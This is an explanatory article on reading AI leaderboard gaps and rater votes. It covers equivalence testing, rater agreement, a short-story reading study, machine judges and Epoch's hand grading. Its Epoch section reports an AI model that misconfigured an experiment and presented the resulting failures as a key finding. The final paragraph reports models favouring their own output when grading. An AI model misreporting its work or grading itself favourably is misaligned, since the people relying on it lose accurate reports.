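The win rate more than doubled, while the score on the knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena rightly points out that this was a fixed test with a machine judge, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much from Arena's human voters. The model was also small and had little other tuning, and a leading model has probably already learned most of what it could from such data. Still, the improvement is equivalent to about 200 rating points, and a tenth of that on Arena would be enough to move a leading company's model from fifth place to first.

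Comparisons between new and old models are also weaker because a retired model keeps a score based on the prompts people sent while it was active. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the final order of the others. LMArena promised to mark retired models explicitly.

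### Deciding whether a rank difference should affect a choice

A reader who is choosing between two models can ignore the ranks and work from the scores:

1. Find the ranking closest to the intended work. A lead in general chat is weak evidence about building websites.
2. Convert the gap to a win rate and ask whether it would matter if it were exactly right. Gemini 4 Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon predicts 51 wins in 100, and on Arena's figures a typical task costs 5 cents with Carbon and 3 cents with Argon. Many buyers could stop here and take the cheaper model.
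3. If the gap would matter, square the two numbers after the ± signs, add them and take the square root. If the gap is smaller than the result, the votes don't show which model is ahead. Someone comparing many pairs should ask for a larger gap.
4. Check that the lead holds up with and without style control, and that Arena hasn't marked the score as preliminary. Be doubtful of a lead of less than about 15 points if the model is new and its developer may have tested many versions.
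5. If the models still seem close and the choice is expensive to reverse, collect votes on your own prompts.

Suppose a company is choosing between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2. On the text leaderboard at the end of November, Carbon had 1,527 ± 10 points and Fable had 1,502 ± 8. The 25-point gap is larger than its uncertainty of 13, and with that gap Carbon is expected to beat Fable 53.6 percent of the time. Carbon also costs about a fifth as much for a typical task, so it is the easy choice for general chat.

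If the company builds websites, the order reverses. Fable, at a slightly different setting, had 1,822 ± 15 points for web development and Carbon had 1,769 ± 15. The gap is 53 ± 21 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 57.6 percent for Fable. Fable's list price is four times Carbon's, so the company has to decide whether about 15 more wins than losses in every 100 requests are worth the higher price.

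## Telling equal quality from a difference raters cannot see

Suppose a company asks its customers to compare two models' answers to tax questions, and the votes split almost evenly. The answers may be equally good. But perhaps one model sometimes cites repealed rules and customers don't notice, or half of the customers always like short answers and the other half always like long ones. The company may also have too few votes to show a difference. If one model's true win rate is 60 percent, 60 votes will still come out within five percentage points of even about a quarter of the time.

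The vote totals look alike in all four cases, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes | Calculate the range of win rates that the votes allow | The range includes leads big enough to matter |
| Settled but opposite tastes | Show raters some of the same pairs again | Raters match their own earlier choices far more often than they match each other's |
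| A real difference that raters miss | Check the answers without a vote | The check favors one model |
| Equal quality | All of these tests | None of them turns up another explanation |

No test directly shows that two models are equal in quality, so the case for equality depends on how thoroughly the evaluator has looked for other explanations. Several explanations can apply to the same votes. The prompts can also make two models look equal, either because each model is clearly better on half of them or because they are so easy that almost any two models would tie.

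### How many votes it takes to show that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test can't show that two models are equal, because it starts by assuming they are, and a small study will usually fail to reject that assumption. Neither an 11 to 9 split nor a 1,010 to 990 split is significant, but only the larger sample rules out a win rate of 60 percent. Lee argues that many inconclusive comparisons are too small to detect the difference in question. On this view, a study whose size was never justified is poor evidence for or against an improvement.

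Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof, so the evaluator must show that any difference between the models is too small to matter. The evaluator first chooses the smallest model margin that would matter, say 0.02, which is a win rate of 52 percent or about 14 Arena points. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level. One tests whether the votes rule out a lead of 0.02 or more for model A, and the other does the same for model B. If both leads are ruled out, the evaluator can call the models equivalent within that limit.

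Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false alarm here, because both have to succeed. The procedure amounts to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval for the margin lies entirely between −0.02 and +0.02. (It is 90 percent and not 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error at its own end.)

The number of votes follows from the same standard error as before, 1/(2√*n*) for *n* decisive votes. A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed margin. To pass, the observed margin must therefore be at least 1.645 standard errors inside the limit. If the models really are equal, the observed margin will fall within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90 percent of the time. So for 90 percent power, the limit must be twice 1.645 standard errors from zero:

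0.02 = 3.29 / (2√*n*)

*n* = (3.29 / 0.04)² ≈ 6,800

This is close to the 6,600 votes needed to detect a margin of 0.02. The next table gives the figures for other limits. The last column shows what happens if one model is better by a true margin of half the limit.

| Largest margin to tolerate | In Arena points | Decisive votes if the models are equal | Decisive votes if the true margin is half the limit |
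|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 | 270 | 860 |
| 0.05 | 35 | 1,100 | 3,400 |
| 0.02 | 14 | 6,800 | 21,400 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 27,100 | 85,600 |

Two different models are rarely exactly equal, so it is often safer to plan from the last column. Showing equivalence at a limit of 0.02 requires at least about 1,700 decisive votes. With fewer, the interval extends beyond the limits even if the votes split exactly 50–50.

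Suppose an evaluator collects 6,800 decisive votes and A wins 3,430 of them. A's win rate is 0.004 above one half, with a 90 percent interval from about −0.006 to 0.014, so the models pass the equivalence test. If A wins 3,480, the interval runs from 0.002 to 0.022 and crosses the limit. The ordinary test for a difference, which uses the wider 95 percent interval, just misses significance. The study then shows neither a difference nor equivalence, and the evaluator should report that the question is still open.

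A very large study can show both that one model is better and that the difference is smaller than the evaluator cares about. For example, if model A wins 50.5 percent of 100,000 decisive votes, its lead is statistically significant but may be too small to matter to the evaluator.

The evaluator has to base the limit on the decision the study is for and set it before seeing the votes. Otherwise, the evaluator could easily make two models count as equivalent by widening the limit. At a limit of 0.10, about 270 votes may be enough, but a model that wins nearly 60 percent of the time then counts as "equivalent".

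The evaluator must also decide whether the limit of 0.02 applies to the win rate among decisive votes or to a win rate that counts ties as half-wins. With a tie rate of 24 percent, the first option requires about 8,900 votes in all to collect 6,800 decisive ones. The second requires about 5,100 in all, because ties then count as evidence that the models are close.

Passing the test shows only that the tie isn't due to too few votes. If one model's answer relies on a repealed tax rule and customers can't recognize the error, a thousand of them may split evenly between the two answers, and ten thousand more votes from such customers wouldn't reveal the difference.

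### Asking the same people again

When two people disagree about a pair of answers, they may have different tastes, or both may be guessing. A researcher can find out by showing each of them the same pair again later. A person with a settled taste will usually make the same choice, while one who is guessing will do so half the time.

The agreement formula extends to this case. For one pair of answers, let *m* be the item margin and let *t* be a rater's personal deviation from it. This rater chooses A with probability ½ + *m* + *t*. Across all raters, *t* averages zero, because *m* already contains whatever they have in common. Two independent choices by people drawn at random agree with probability ½ + 2*m*², as before. Two independent choices by the same person agree with probability ½ + 2(*m* + *t*)². Multiplying out that square gives *m*², *t*² and a term in *m* × *t*, which disappears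 in the average. So over many pairs and raters:

agreement between raters = ½ + 2 × (average of *m*²)

agreement with oneself = ½ + 2 × (average of *m*²) + 2 × (average of *t*²)

The difference between the two rates is due to personal taste. Dividing it by everything above chance gives the personal share of the stable signal:

personal share = (self-agreement − agreement between raters) / (self-agreement − ½)

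If people agree with themselves 80 percent of the time and with each other 60 percent of the time, the personal share of their repeatable preference is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. They share the remaining third with other raters.

The two rates also show how much of the variation in votes is noise, which is twice the distance between self-agreement and 100 percent.

| Agreement with oneself | Agreement between raters | Shared preference | Personal taste | Noise |
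|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Raters agree with each other 50 percent of the time both in the top row, where no rater has a stable preference, and in the bottom row, where every rater has a stable preference but it is unrelated to the other raters' preferences.

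What to do next depends on whether the result comes from noise or from differences in taste. More votes from anyone will average out noise, but more votes from the same few people won't average out their tastes. A new group of raters with a different mix of tastes could produce a clear winner. If the company's customers do divide into those who like short answers and those who like long ones, it might do better to offer a length setting than to pick one model for everybody.

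The second judgment has to be independent of the first, which is hard to arrange. People who remember their earlier choice may repeat it to be consistent, and self-agreement will then be too high. A delay helps, as does mixing the repeated pairs with new ones. The evaluator should also randomize which response appears on the left each time. If the sides stay the same, a rater who always clicks on the left will agree with themselves every time and appear to have consistent preferences. Random sides reduce that rater's self-agreement to about half, the rate expected from guessing.

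A small repeat study gives only a rough estimate. With 200 repeated judgments and 200 pairs of judgments by different people, the two thirds in the example could be anywhere from about 43 to 90 percent.

Raters can also differ consistently because some notice errors that others miss, not because their tastes differ. An accountant may always reject an answer that uses a repealed rule, while a customer who misses the error may always prefer that answer because it sounds more confident. When self-agreement is much higher than agreement between raters, it is worth asking raters for their reasons before concluding that they merely like different things.

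A tie button gives a hint with less effort, since two people who see no difference can both call a tie, while people with opposite tastes will name opposite winners. In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) had two people judge the same 350 pairs of small pictures that language models had drawn by writing code. The form had one tie button for two valid pictures and another for two invalid ones. The two people agreed on 247 pairs (70.6 percent), and 121 of those shared verdicts were ties. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60, so they agreed far more often than they would have by chance.

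When a machine judge scored the two pictures within half a point of each other on a five-point scale, 66.7 percent of the agreed verdicts were ties. When its scores were at least two points apart, 34.1 percent were ties. Many of these ties therefore seem to reflect a real similarity between the pictures. A third is still a lot for pictures with such different scores, though a person may reject two bad pictures even if one is worse. Two people who agree on a tie may also both have missed the same difference.

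### Seven readers and sixty pairs of stories

The very low alpha of 0.070 mentioned earlier comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). The study tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering write better short stories than models without that training. It compared GPT-5, at two reasoning settings, with GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The researchers call these frontier models, though newer ones have since replaced them.

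The three comparisons used the same 20 premises, such as a god with a humble shrine whom one girl visits every year. This produced 60 pairs of stories, with each story about 500 words long. Seven undergraduates in English and psychology, whom the researchers chose from 70 applicants, read every pair without knowing which models had written it. For each pair, they chose separately which story was more authentic, emotionally stirring, empathetic, engaging and complex, and which they preferred overall. They could not choose a tie.

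A machine judge built from several open language models scored each story from 1 to 5 on the five qualities. The researchers counted the story with the higher average score as the judge's choice.

| Comparison | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the machine judge chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic setting, with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high setting, with GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% | 100% |
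| DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% | 95% |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | | 98.3% |

The alpha of 0.070 is an average over the six questions. On overall preference alone it was 0.038, and two readers chose the same story 51.9 percent of the time. They agreed most about empathy, at 59.2 percent.

One explanation is that there were too few readers. All three intervals include 50 percent, and they are wide because they allow for another seven people having different tastes. When the researchers kept the same readers and resampled only the pairs, GPT-5 came out ahead of GPT-4o at least 99.9 percent of the time. These seven readers did lean toward GPT-5, but it is uncertain whether another seven would, and more stories wouldn't settle that.

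The researchers think it more likely that agreement was low because the stories were close in quality and the readers valued different things. Their best evidence is that one reader chose the reasoning model in 80 percent of pairs and another in 36.7 percent. If all seven readers had a 55.2 percent chance of choosing it in each pair, at least one would reach 80 percent in fewer than one study in a thousand. So at least some readers had a lasting preference for one kind of story.

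But that preference can explain only a little of the disagreement. If the other five readers were close to the average, differences of this kind would raise a reader's self-agreement by only two or three percentage points. The rest of the disagreement must come from tastes that vary from story to story, or from noise. No reader judged the same pair twice, so the study can't separate the two. If readers would have agreed with themselves 80 percent of the time on a second judgment, about 94 percent of their stable preference was personal, but if the figure was only 52 percent, they were close to guessing.

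The study offers several other signs that the readers weren't guessing, and some are weaker than they look:

- **Unanimous verdicts.** All seven readers preferred the same story in three pairs. But if everyone had voted at random, about one unanimous pair in 60 would be normal, and three or more would turn up about 7 percent of the time.
- **Consistent answers.** For six of the seven readers, the choice on at least one quality, such as engagement, closely matched the overall choice, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83. This rules out random clicking. It doesn't rule out a reader who forms a passing impression and then answers all six questions to fit it.
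- **Different weights.** The researchers estimated how much each quality contributed to each reader's overall choice and found different patterns. They had only 60 overall choices per reader from which to estimate five weights, and they describe the resulting groups as exploratory.
- **Time spent.** The fastest reader took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which means nearly 600 words a minute with no time left for the questions. The researchers kept this reader, a professional reader by their account, partly because dropping those votes changed the win rates by less than two points. But dropping a person who clicked at random would also change them very little, since random votes split about evenly and so did everybody else's.

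The readers' comments are more persuasive. On one pair that split 4 to 3, one reader liked the first story for being straightforward about the stages of life, while another preferred the second for its deeper portrait of the god. On a different pair, one reader called a story "very nonsensical" and another called it "very cute". These readers noticed similar things and judged them differently. However, the study collected only 112 comments on 420 readings, and people can invent a reason for a choice they nearly made the other way.

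The narrower questions also revealed differences that the overall question hid. Readers found GPT-5's stories more empathetic about 69 percent of the time at either setting, and both intervals exclude 50 percent. They found R1's stories more stirring 61.4 percent of the time but more engaging only 39.3 percent of the time, though the second figure is less certain. Strengths and weaknesses like these can cancel out when a reader has to choose one story. Five of the study's 18 intervals exclude 50 percent, while chance alone would produce about one.

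The design has other limits. The readers were all from one university, and each comparison used only one story from each model per premise. Readers who saw no difference also had to choose because there was no tie button, which may have made indifference look like disagreement. The results fit stable differences in taste better than pure guessing, but the proportion of each is unknown.

### Why a consistent machine judge doesn't settle it

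The machine judge chose the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. This does not necessarily mean that the readers missed a difference in quality.

The 98.3 and 55.2 percent figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of pairs and the second a share of readers' votes. If 55.2 percent of readers preferred the reasoning model on every pair, a majority of seven would choose it in about 61 percent of pairs, still far below 98.3 percent. On the DeepSeek stories, the judge's overall choice matched the readers' majority in only 30 percent of pairs.

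Such consistency shows that the two kinds of story differ, but a much simpler measure shows this too. The researchers calculated how hard each story was for a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict, and the reasoning model's story was harder to predict in all 60 pairs. That doesn't prove that the reasoning model's stories were better.

The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's on average. Sentence length can't fully explain the judge's preference for reasoning models, because R1 and V3 wrote sentences of nearly the same length. All five versions of the judge favored the reasoning models, but three of them used the same language model, so they don't provide five independent results.

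Above all, the judge didn't apply an independent standard, because the researchers had set it up to predict how people rated an older collection of 97 stories, many of them by weaker models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.644 with those ratings, which probably overstates how well it predicts them because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the versions. Since the judge imitates readers, its scores can't show that readers are wrong. An evaluator who wants to show that needs evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's overall impression.

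### Running code and checking facts

Code allows the most direct check, because voters on BigCodeArena can run both programs before they choose. Zhuo and colleagues, who introduced the site in 2025, presented this as a way to get more reliable preferences. Yet in Lee's analysis, 41 percent of the pairs of models on the site were near-tied, compared with 17.6 percent on Arena and 14.2 percent in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on generated images.

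Running the code may still have helped. The three datasets covered different models, and the BigCodeArena figure is unreliable because it includes pairs with very few votes. To measure what running the code adds, the same people would have to choose between two programs after reading them and again after running them.

Running a program also shows only what the voter happens to try. Two calculators may both add whole numbers correctly while one of them fails on decimals. Automated tests can cover many more cases, and the evaluator can analyze the results much like votes. Suppose two models write programs for the same 300 tasks. Both pass the tests on 225 tasks and both fail on 15, which leaves 60 tasks that only one of them passes. If model A passes 45 of those and model B passes 15, the chance of a split this uneven between equally reliable models is about 1 in 10,000. Voters who checked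 only whether the programs opened could have split 50–50 on the same tasks.

Facts take longer to check, because someone has to look up each claim. But checking them is the obvious remedy for errors that raters share, as when Anthropic's crowdworkers preferred answers with links that didn't work. Anyone who clicked on the links would have found the problem. A small check can mislead, though, just as a small vote can. If one model gets 4 percent of its claims wrong and another 8 percent, it takes about 740 claims from each to detect the difference reliably. Checking 50 from each would usually miss it.

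An evaluator can also measure how often raters miss errors of a known kind. For example, they can take real pairs of answers, put a false figure into a randomly chosen answer in each pair, and see how much this lowers the altered answers' win rate. If it falls from 50 to 30 percent, many raters are noticing the error. If it stays near 50 percent, an even split between two models is no evidence that they are equally accurate. Comparing an answer with an altered copy of itself would be less realistic, because the false figure would stand out.

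No such check covers everything that matters. Two programs that pass the same tests may differ in how easy they are to maintain, and two accurate answers may differ in clarity.

### Grading slowly against a written standard

A person can grade work that no program can test by checking each answer against a written list of requirements. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for six models on 11 tasks taken from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score was the share of requirements that the model's work met, judged by the same standard Epoch applies to its employees.

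Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe two failures that show why slow grading can matter. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed in too much information, a flaw anyone could see at a glance. GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that was easier to overlook. While running a small experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A reader comparing two finished reports side by side could well have found the report with that finding interesting.

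Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October results with 65 percent each under careful grading. They had also been nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a difference between the next versions of both models, which were again roughly level at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent when graded by hand, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and neither met the standard for an employee.

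This example shows that two models can be level on one summary of their abilities and well apart on another. It doesn't show raters missing a difference, because the index is not a human vote. One reason for the mismatch is that strengths in different areas can offset each other in a single total. Jaeho Lee of Epoch reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first led the index by 166 to 164, it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part.

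The 17-point gap is also uncertain. In a test the size of October's, two or three tasks on which one model did well and the other badly would produce most of such a gap. The gap also depends on which tasks are chosen. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and removing tasks that the best models can do tends to leave those on which they still differ.

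A written standard also reflects someone's taste, in this case Epoch's, and another employer might care less about a cluttered chart. Fixing that taste in advance helps an organization choose a model for its own work, provided that two people grade some of the same answers to check that they read the standard the same way. Having the models do the grading would be riskier, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by people.
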